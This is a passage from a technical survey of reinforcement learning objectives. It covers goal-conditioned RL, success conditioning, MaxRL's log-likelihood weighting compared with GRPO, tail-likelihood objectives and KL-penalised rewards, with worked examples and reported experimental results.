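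$$\log p(g \mid s_0) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log p(g \mid s_t, a_t)\big] - \text{(KL divergences from the policy to a prior over actions)}.$$

They keep the environment's true transition probabilities fixed in the auxiliary distribution, as Levine does, so the policy cannot be optimized as if favourable transitions were more likely than they are. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood of the goal given the last state and action, and it acts as a reward. The learner obtains this reward by fitting a model of the next state to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, so nobody has to design it.

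When the arrival time is unknown, it becomes a second hidden variable. If its distribution is fixed to a geometric prior, the reward at each step is $(1-\gamma)\log p(g \mid s,a)$, which is the earlier reward with the probability replaced by its logarithm. This can change which action is better when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one action leads to a state from which the last step reaches the goal with probability 0.2. Another leads with equal odds to a state where that probability is 0.5 or to one where it is 0.01. The second action has the higher average probability (0.255 against 0.2), but the first has the higher average logarithm ($-1.61$ against $-2.65$).

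Rudner and colleagues tested their algorithm on a navigation task, a four-legged robot and four manipulation tasks. It beat relabelling and two other goal-reaching methods on nearly all six. A hand-made reward was slightly faster only on the navigation task. Tests with parts of the algorithm removed complicate the explanation for these results. The table gives the final distance to the goal as a percentage of the distance at the start of training.

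| Version | Pushing a box (Fetch arm) | Turning a faucet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19 | 13 |
| Crude fixed model of the environment | 15 | 15 |
| Arrival-time distribution held at the prior | 53 | 37 |

The crude model is a Laplace distribution centred on the current state, so using its log-density as the reward amounts to a penalty proportional to the distance from the goal. It works equally well, which suggests that the reward's shape matters more than its accuracy as a likelihood. On these two tasks, learning the distribution of arrival times mattered more. This distribution acts as a discount factor that changes with the situation and ends an attempt early when the goal is out of reach.

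### Learning the future before the goal is known

The distribution of future states is useful for other rewards too. If the reward depends only on the state, then

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_f)\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a future state drawn with the same random waiting time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if three out of ten sampled futures have reward 1 and the others 0, the estimate of $Q$ is 3. A generative model can thus learn the futures from data without rewards and use them later for a task that nobody had in mind at the time.

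Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, build such a model by flow matching, a method that trains a network to transform random noise gradually into samples of data. Their recordings come from many people who wanted different things, so they add a hidden variable $z$ for the person's intention. The training objective derives from the variational bound:

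$$\log q(s_f \mid s,a) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log q(s_f \mid s,a,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_e(z \mid s',a') \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

where the network $p_e$ infers the intention from the next state and action. The intention plays the part that the cluster played for images. Once a reward is available, the method estimates a $Q$ for each intention and trains a policy on the best of them. On 40 benchmark tasks, the median return was 1.8 times that of other pretraining methods, and success rates were 36% higher.

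Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three meanings of reaching a goal: being there as much as possible, with later visits discounted; being there at an exact time; and getting there before a deadline. They prove that the best policy can depend on which meaning is used. In their example, an agent can jump across a river, which works 8% of the time, or take a slower bridge. Suppose the bridge always takes five steps and a failed jump ends the attempt. If the agent must be across after exactly one step, only jumping can work. If it has a deadline of five steps, the bridge is better. With discounted visits, the bridge scores $\gamma^4$ and the jump 0.08, so the bridge is better at $\gamma = 0.9$ (0.66) and worse at $\gamma = 0.5$ (0.0625). The identity between $Q$ and a density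 applies to discounted visits, so a method that relies on it may choose the wrong route for a task with a deadline.

Their account also connects goal-reaching with skill learning, in which an agent without any reward learns a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart from their results. The usual measure is the mutual information between the skill and the outcome, meaning how much the outcome reveals about the skill. The connection is easiest to see with a policy that ignores its instructions. If each of $N$ states is equally likely to be the goal, such a policy ends up at the right one with probability

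$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g P(s_f = g) = \frac{1}{N},$$

whatever it does. Any success beyond $1/N$ comes from behaviour that changes with the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this goal sensitivity. They prove that each meaning of reaching a goal has a matching skill-learning objective, so the right pretraining depends on the later task. The proofs assume finitely many states and a fixed rule that assigns a skill to each goal.

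### Success conditioning

All of these methods learn a value or a density and then choose actions to increase it. A simpler approach keeps the attempts that succeeded and trains the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives this approach a general definition. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the attempts, and let each attempt either succeed or fail. $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's own actions. The success-conditioned policy is the distribution of actions among the successes, and by Bayes' rule

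$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_0}(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

This is the reward teacher of the standard equation, applied in each state. Several methods with separate histories have this form.

| Method | What counts as success | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with fine-tuning | the answer passes a check | sample answers, discard failures, fit the rest |
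| Goal-conditioned imitation | the attempt reaches $g$ | relabel attempts with states they reached, fit the actions |
| Decision Transformer (2021) | the total reward has a stated value | fit actions given the state and the total reward, then request a high total |

For goal-conditioned imitation with random waiting times, the factor $Q/V$ is the density of $g$ after the action, divided by the average of that density over actions. Imitating relabelled attempts therefore uses the same density that contrastive RL estimates, but it multiplies the old policy by this density instead of picking the action that maximizes it.

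As with the reward teacher, the first gradient step of this imitation is a rescaled REINFORCE step, and later steps can reuse the same batch.

### What one round achieves

Imitating successes does not always produce an optimal policy, although the Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions", according to the paper's abstract. In Russo's counterexample, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that picks each half of the time succeeds with probability 0.5. The better option makes up 50.5% of its successes, so the policy conditioned on success chooses that option with probability 0.505 and succeeds with probability 0.50005. One round of imitation therefore achieves 1% of the largest possible gain, which is 0.005.

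Success conditioning does optimise something, however. Russo defines the action-influence of a state as the variance of $Q$ over the policy's actions, divided by $V^2$. It measures how much the random choice of action affects success. For the size of the policy change, Russo uses the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the two policies are equal:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)} - 1.$$

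Because $\pi_+/\pi_0 = Q/V$, the divergence of $\pi_+$ from $\pi_0$ equals the action-influence. So does the relative gain from taking one action from $\pi_+$ and then continuing with the old policy:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a)\,Q(a) - V}{V} = \frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^2 - V^2}{V^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2}.$$

In the two-option problem, all three quantities are $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$. In the three-answer example, they are $0.21/0.09 = 2.33$, and the success rate rises by 233%, from 0.30 to 1. When a task has several steps and the new policy acts at every step, the gain is at least this large.

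Russo's theorem states that $\pi_+$ exactly solves a trust-region problem. The problem is to maximise an estimate of improvement while limiting how far the policy may move. The estimate assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The move is measured by the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that successful attempts visit, and the limit equals the action-influence averaged in the same way. The estimated gain is the average product of the relative change in each action's probability and the action's relative advantage, $(Q-V)/V$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is largest for a given amount of change when the two are proportional, and in $\pi_+$ they are equal.

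The theorem does not establish whether this is a good amount of change. Every policy of the form $\pi_0\,(1 + c\,(Q-V)/V)$ solves the same problem with a different limit, as long as no probability becomes negative, and success conditioning always has $c = 1$. In the two-option problem, $c = 100$ would choose the better option every time. The fixed $c$ has the advantage that exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse, and a round that improves the policy only a little also changes it only a little. A developer could therefore estimate the improvement from how much the model changed, without sampling or grading new answers. Russo leaves open how well this works in large-scale training.

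The chi-squared limit also tightly restricts how much the new policy can favour rare actions. If the old policy takes an action once in a million times, a limit of 1 on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ allows the new policy to take it 9.5% of the time, while the same limit on the chi-squared divergence allows only 0.1%. Dropping actions increases the divergence much less, so the new policy may concentrate on a single action, provided that the old policy often took it.

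### Repeating the step

Russo left open what happens when a policy is repeatedly conditioned on its own successes. Brun and Sun (2026) give an answer in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. In a problem with one decision, each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and renormalises, so the odds of choosing the better of Russo's two options grow by a factor of $0.505/0.495 = 1.0202$ per round.

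| Rounds | Probability of the better option | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 1% |
| 55 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 110 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 230 | 0.99 | 98% |

Brun and Sun prove that the policy converges to the best one that uses only actions the first policy already takes with some probability, since an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The result requires finitely many states and actions, exact values of $Q$, and a positive value in every state under the first policy. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For discounted problems with many steps, their bound is $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large, while standard planning algorithms need about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. Štrupl and colleagues (2022) had already proved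 convergence for reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update, but they did not establish how many rounds pass before convergence becomes fast.

The requirement of exact values is unrealistic. A batch of ten answers from the three-answer model often contains no C. A model that fits the batch's successes perfectly then gives C a probability of zero, and no later round can raise it. A real model rarely fits so exactly, but Russo also warns that progress could stall if the policy collapses in this way, because the method doesn't force it to explore.

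### When success was luck

Successful attempts include favourable accidents as well as good decisions. An imitator can copy the decisions but not the accidents, so it may end up in states that the successes seldom visited, where it has had little training. Russo shows that if the fitted model's imitation loss is $\Delta$ above the minimum, its success rate differs from that of $\pi_+$ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ compares how often the successes and the imitator visit each state. When a language model writes text, each token is added to the ones before it, so $M = 1$, and an excess loss of 0.02 can change the success rate by at most 0.10. In an environment with chance events, $M$ can be much larger.

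Luck distorts learning more when success is defined in a way that favours lucky outcomes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) showed that return-conditioned models find the best policy only under strong assumptions, and Paster and colleagues (2022) showed that requesting a very high return selects lucky outcomes. The earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.2 illustrates this. A policy that picks each option half of the time earns 0.9 on average.

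| Definition of success | Probability of the sure reward after one round | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random label, success with probability reward/4 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Reward above 0 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Reward above 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Russo recommends the random label as the faithful way to turn a bounded reward into success or failure, because the success rate is then proportional to the average reward and the guarantee of improvement holds. A threshold can do better or worse, because it multiplies the faithful label's gain by the ratio of the square roots of the action-influences and by the correlation between the threshold's $Q$ and the true one. With a threshold of 0, these factors are 6 and $+1$, so the gain is six times as large. With a threshold of 1, they are 9 and $-1$, and the policy gets worse, because only the gamble can give a reward above 1. Russo finds the same pattern with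 100 options, one that is good and reliable and 99 that are mediocre and erratic. Moderately high thresholds beat the faithful label, but beyond a certain point the method picks the erratic options.

Relabelled goals can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose one button leads to goal A 60% of the time and to goal B otherwise, and a second button does the reverse. The best policy presses the first button for A and the second for B, and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose this policy is told to reach each goal equally often, and its attempts are then relabelled with the goals they reached. Of the attempts that reached A, 40% used the second button, because the policy had been told to reach B and missed. A policy that imitates these attempts presses the second button 40% of the time when told to reach A, and its success rate falls to 52%.

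This does not contradict Russo's theorem. The pooled attempts used each button half the time, and 52% improves on the 50% that a policy that does the same would achieve. But the goal-conditioned policy was already better than its pooled attempts. Contrastive RL avoids the problem here because A is more likely after the first button in the same attempts, and the policy picks the button with the higher density. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the approaches on fixed recordings of a four-legged robot in mazes. On the two versions of the largest maze, contrastive RL scored 49 and 54, goal-conditioned imitation 32 and 37, and Decision Transformer 0.0 and 0.2.

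## Average success rate or log-likelihood of success

The first gradient step of imitating successes equals the REINFORCE step divided by the success rate. For a single prompt, the division only changes the length of the step. A language model trains one set of parameters on thousands of prompts with different success rates, so the division also changes how much each prompt influences the model.

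### Two ways of adding up success

Suppose a checker marks every answer right or wrong. Let $p(x)$ be the pass rate on prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of $\log p(x)$ instead. The two gradients are

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla_\theta\, p(x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\, p(x)\right].$$

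The factor $1/p$ gives hard prompts more weight. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.90 on another, and can improve on only one of them, raising either the hard prompt to 0.10 or the easy one to 0.96. Improving the easy prompt raises the average pass rate more, because that prompt gains 0.06 rather than 0.05. Improving the hard prompt raises the log-likelihood more, by 0.69 rather than 0.065. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms, so it equals the logarithm of the chance of solving both prompts with one attempt each. That chance is 0.045 now, and would be 0.090 after improving the hard prompt or 0.048 after improving the easy one.

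The choice matters more when a user can draw several answers and keep one that passes. The probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is called pass@k, or coverage. Pass@16 would rise from 0.56 to 0.81 for the hard prompt, but it is already almost exactly 1 for the easy prompt.

### Log-likelihood as a sum of pass@k

All $k$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm in these failure probabilities:

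$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, and the factor $1/k$ cancels the $k$. At a pass rate of 0.05, the successive terms multiply $\nabla_\theta p$ by 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, which sum to $1/p = 20$.

Expected reward keeps only the term for $k=1$, which is why Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of the likelihood. The approximation is good for easy prompts, where it gives a weight of 1 instead of 1.11 at $p = 0.9$, and bad for hard ones. Stopping after $T$ terms gives the weight

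$$w_T(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

which equals 1 at $T=1$ and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows.

### Dividing by the successes

With a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, the REINFORCE formula for $\nabla_\theta\, p$ turns the likelihood gradient into an average over correct answers only:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big].$$

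The average is over the success-conditioned distribution, which solves Russo's chi-squared problem. MaxRL, from Tajwar and colleagues, estimates this average by drawing $N$ answers and averaging the gradients of the $K$ correct ones. REINFORCE sums the same $K$ gradients but divides by $N$.

Changing the divisor changes what the method maximises. The expected REINFORCE update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ for any $N$, so extra samples only reduce the noise. The MaxRL update is zero when $K = 0$. When $K$ is at least 1, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, its expected value is $\nabla_\theta \log p$. Its expected value over both cases is therefore $w_N(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, the gradient of the expansion cut off after $N$ terms. For the prompt with pass rate 0.05, the weight is 1 with one sample, 3.7 with four, 11.2 with sixteen and almost 20 with 128. The weight cannot exceed $N$, so with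 sixteen samples a prompt with pass rate 0.001 gets a weight of 15.9, whereas the likelihood gradient gives it 1,000.

The working algorithm also subtracts a baseline, so each answer gets the weight $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$, where $\bar r = K/N$. With one success among sixteen answers, the success gets $+15$ and each failure gets $-1$. With fifteen successes, each success gets $+0.07$ and the single failure gets $-1$. The algorithm skips groups without any success. Because the baseline averages to zero only over all groups, skipping some removes one term from the expansion. Sixteen samples therefore give an expansion of order 15, and the weight at a success rate of 0.05 is 10.7 instead of 11.2.

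"Likelihood" here means the total probability of all correct answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that $\log p$ has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood when a prompt has several correct answers. Like the reward in the three-answer example, $\log p$ does not determine the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answers.

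### Prompts without a success

If a model's pass rate on a prompt is 0.05, there is a 44% chance that 16 sampled answers are all wrong. At a pass rate of 0.001, the chance is 98%. When all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the data supply the correct answer.

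A method could instead keep the baseline in failed groups, which lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) includes this option, but Tajwar and colleagues found that skipping these groups worked better. A few wrong answers give little information about which of the vast number of possible texts is right.

Another option is to keep sampling until a correct answer appears. Davis and Recht prove that averaging the gradient over a fixed number of these successes gives an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta \log p$. This takes $1/p$ samples per success on average, which is 20 for the hard prompt and 1,000 at a pass rate of 0.001. If the model cannot solve the prompt at all, sampling never stops. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient can make progress when neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer.

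Extra weight on rare successes makes empty groups, those with no correct answer, less common later in training. Raising the pass rate from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the chance that a group of sixteen is empty from 44% to 19%. In Tajwar and colleagues' training runs, MaxRL found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training went on.

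### The weight each method gives a prompt

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in large groups GRPO multiplies $\nabla_\theta\, p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht integrate this weight and find that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The normalisation therefore also changes the objective, although designers usually justify such normalisations as a way to reduce noise.

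| Method | Function of the pass rate | Weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ | At $p=0.05$ | At $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | $-\sum_{k\le 16}(1-p)^k/k$ | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Log-likelihood | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives both the hard and the easy prompt a larger weight than expected reward does. Its function gains 0.19 from the improvement on the hard prompt and 0.24 from the improvement on the easy one, so the easy improvement ranks higher, as it does under expected reward. GRPO's weight is smallest at $p=0.5$, where it is 2, and rises to 10 at $p=0.99$. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this rise contributes to the loss of coverage that other researchers have reported after GRPO training on data with many easy prompts.

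The size of a prompt's update depends on both its weight and $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which is itself small on hard prompts. If a single score decides between the right answer and everything else, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that score is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this by the weight gives the gradient with respect to the score. For expected reward, this gradient is about twice as large on the easy prompt as on the hard one (0.09 against 0.05). For GRPO, the two gradients are closer (0.30 and 0.22). For log-likelihood, the gradient is 9.5 times as large on the hard prompt as on the easy one (0.95 against 0.10).

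GRPO's push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at a pass rate of $p = 0.5$. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) recommends choosing training tasks near that point, because a balanced group has the most pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. With sixteen samples, a group contains both right and wrong answers 56% of the time at a pass rate of 0.05 and almost always at 0.5. The recommendation depends on the objective, however, because under log-likelihood the expected push is $1-p$, which is largest for the hardest prompts.

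### Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards

Image classification allows a direct comparison with maximum likelihood, because ordinary cross-entropy training optimizes the exact log-likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network from scratch on ImageNet. In the reinforcement learning versions, the network sampled labels for each image and received a reward of 1 for the correct one. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. GRPO improved but stayed behind, and REINFORCE learned almost nothing. An untrained network guesses correctly about once in a thousand tries, so the likelihood weight is about 1,000. MaxRL's weight is about 640 with 1,024 samples but only 15 with 16 samples.

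As calculated, the gradient for individual images was largest near a pass rate of 0 for MaxRL and cross-entropy, and near 0.5 for GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues add that REINFORCE may have failed because the network was trained from scratch, since REINFORCE does produce usable gradients with a pretrained model.

The next test used a million mazes on a 17-by-17 grid, so that the model never ran out of new ones. A transformer with about 3 million parameters had brief supervised training, then 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning with between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. The test compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of a prompt's other samples as the baseline. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

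The opposite case is a small data set that the model sees many times. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, trained for 50 epochs on the school word problems of GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 epochs. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them at about 30 epochs and was still improving at the end. Additional runs compared MaxRL with GRPO plus an entropy bonus and with PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis (2025) that maximises pass@k for one chosen $k$, here 16. All figures are percentages, and every run used 128 samples per prompt.

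| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the methods differ little with a single attempt but greatly with many. After GRPO training, 255 more attempts at each maze help with only 3.4% of the mazes, so the model solves nearly every maze either almost always or almost never. The GSM8K training prompts split the same way under GRPO and RLOO, while MaxRL kept many prompts at intermediate pass rates.

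In their largest test, Tajwar and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 samples per problem and 1,000 training steps. They evaluated the models on four benchmarks. In 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL had higher coverage than both the untrained base model and the GRPO-trained one. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, repeated sampling was 2.3 to 19.2 times more efficient for the MaxRL models than for the GRPO models. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better, though the smaller model trailed GRPO early in training.

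MaxRL's advantage over GRPO is smaller without a checker. When the 4-billion-parameter model answers by majority vote over thousands of samples, MaxRL scores 74.0% on MATH-500 and GRPO scores 72.4%. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, MaxRL scores 26.7% and GRPO scores 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether MaxRL taught the model anything beyond what it could already do. With 4,096 attempts at each AIME problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30, while the base and GRPO models solved 23 each. The MaxRL model was the only one to solve three of the problems, and it succeeded in only 15 of its 12,288 attempts at them. The base model may also be able to solve them at a slightly lower rate, since a model that solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 4,096. However, both the base and GRPO models assigned the 15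 correct solutions a much lower likelihood than typical wrong answers from the base model.

Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, used MaxRL's weights to train a 3-billion-parameter model that writes its own program-verification tasks and then solves them. In early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between these weights and GRPO's. With eight samples per task, a single success gets a weight of 7 under MaxRL and 2.6 under GRPO, and the gap would be larger with more samples.

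### Whether the function should matter

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. If there is only one prompt, every increasing function ranks models in the same order. If there are many prompts and the model is flexible enough, every increasing function is highest when the model answers all of them correctly. They compare this to choosing between two standard classification losses, which give similar classifiers when data are plentiful. They acknowledge that the function can affect the course of training.

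The experiments suggest that the explanation lies in the course of training. Expected-reward training scored below MaxRL at pass@1, and PKPO scored below it at pass@16, with 76.7% against 92.2% on mazes and 53.6% against 60.3% on GSM8K. Each method maximises that metric directly, so each stopped short of what the model could reach. Prompts dropping out of training because they yield no successes could explain this, and MaxRL does keep more prompts in training. The weights do not explain everything, though. PKPO gives almost no weight to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, so it should leave many mazes solved only some of the time, but its coverage barely grew between 1 and 256 attempts.

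With a penalty for leaving the pretrained model, different functions of the pass rate no longer share a maximum, even for a perfectly flexible model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for pass@k minus a multiple $\rho$ of the KL divergence from a reference model. This policy is the reference model tilted by $\exp(r/\rho_x)$, where the effective temperature $\rho_x$ differs from prompt to prompt. The same form holds for other functions of the pass rate, with $\rho_x$ equal to $\rho$ divided by the function's weight at the solution. With $\rho = 1$ and a reference pass rate of 0.05, the best policy has a pass rate of 0.125 for expected reward and 0.40 for log-likelihood. At a reference pass rate of 0.90, both give 0.96.

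Zheng argues that the objective closest to $\log p$ is not always best. Zheng's family of objectives uses the weight $p^{-\gamma}$, which gives expected reward at $\gamma = 0$ and log-likelihood at $\gamma = 1$, and emphasises hard prompts even more when $\gamma > 1$. Each objective has an unbiased estimator that multiplies the average gradient of the successes by a multiplier that depends on $K$. For one success among sixteen, the multiplier is 0.06 at $\gamma=0$, 0.28 at $\gamma=0.5$, 1 at $\gamma=1$ and 8.5 at $\gamma=2$. Under log-likelihood, a group with one success therefore moves the model as far as a group with sixteen, although a single answer determines the direction. The noise grows with the square of the multiplier.

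Even without noise, the best $\gamma$ depends on the metric the developer will use to judge the model. Zheng compares objectives by how much one small update of fixed length improves that metric, treating the prompts as independent. For the prompts with pass rates 0.05 and 0.9, using Zheng's rough estimate that a prompt's responsiveness is $p(1-p)$, the expected-reward update raises average pass@1 about 1.5 times as much as the log-likelihood update. The log-likelihood update raises pass@16 about 1.7 times as much as the expected-reward update. This result fits MaxRL's slow start on GSM8K but cannot explain its later lead, because a calculation for one update doesn't capture which prompts will still produce successes thousands of updates later. Zheng argues from derivations and stylised curves, and proposes adjusting $\gamma$ during training by weighing the expected improvement against the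 noise.

### Rewards with degrees

In many tasks, rewards vary by degree instead of being simply right or wrong, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs. A simple extension of MaxRL maximises the logarithm of each prompt's average reward, and in Tajwar and colleagues' tests it beat GRPO on mazes where shorter paths received higher rewards. But a model that always does moderately well can have the same average reward as one that is only sometimes excellent.

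Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat a graded reward as a collection of yes-or-no questions: did the reward exceed 0.1, did it exceed 0.2, and so on for every threshold $\tau$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the average over thresholds of the probability of exceeding them. Their objective averages the logarithms instead:

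$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 P(r > \tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{tail}} = \int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\,d\tau.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of reaching the threshold is $p$ for every threshold, so $J_{\text{tail}}$ is $\log p$. The gradient is again a sum over $k$ with weights $1/k$, but each term is now the gradient of the expected best reward among $k$ samples.

To estimate the gradient, the method divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four samples have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best sample alone receives it from 0.5 to 0.9. The resulting weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, whereas REINFORCE divides each reward by four, which gives 0.05, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.225. Weighting the thresholds equally is a choice, and Ramasubramanian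 and colleagues prove that any other positive weighting is equivalent to rescaling the reward first.

The method was tested on tasks where good outcomes are rare. In mazes, the starting models ranged from finding a shortest path 1% of the time to 0.01% of the time. GRPO and RLOO did about as well as the new method from the better starting models but failed to learn reliably from the worst ones. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, the new method and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt, but the new method needed only 8 samples to match RLOO's pass@1024 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

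The last task asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up if the new program passed all tests and 0 otherwise, so copying the input reliably earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. More than 98% of their outputs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The tail objective reached an average reward of 2.92, higher than both methods, even though they are designed to maximise average reward. On test programs, the best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO. A single output from the model trained with the tail objective was less likely to be correct than one from the copying models, so the gain is most useful when someone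 can run the tests and discard the failures.

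## Reward with a penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Expected reward and the log-likelihood of success both leave open how a model should divide its probability among the correct answers. Developers often settle this with a penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from it:

$$J_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r(y)] - \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

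The temperature $\rho$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. (Many language-model papers call it $\beta$.)

### The target behind the penalty

Multiply the reference model by the exponentiated reward and renormalise. The result is the tilted distribution:

$$t_\rho(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\rho}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\rho}.$$

Its logarithm is $\log p_{\text{ref}} + r/\rho - \log Z$. Substituting that into $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, t_\rho)$, multiplying by $\rho$ and rearranging, as in the earlier proof for reward plus entropy, gives

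$$J_\rho(\theta) = \rho \log Z - \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, t_\rho).$$

The first term does not depend on the model, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as fitting the tilted distribution by reverse KL. The penalised reward is the earlier bound for the optimality variable multiplied by $\rho$, with the frozen reference as the prior and the trained model as $q$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the equivalence still holds when the model cannot represent $t_\rho$. The best available model is then the one with the smallest reverse KL to $t_\rho$.

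In the three-answer example, with reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and rewards (0, 1, 1), the maximum of the objective at temperature $\rho = 1$ is $\log Z = 0.416$. The untrained model scores 0.30. A model that is always right and keeps the original odds between B and C scores $1 - 1.204 = -0.204$, which is lower than the untrained model. At $\rho = 0.1$ the same model scores 0.88, almost exactly the maximum.

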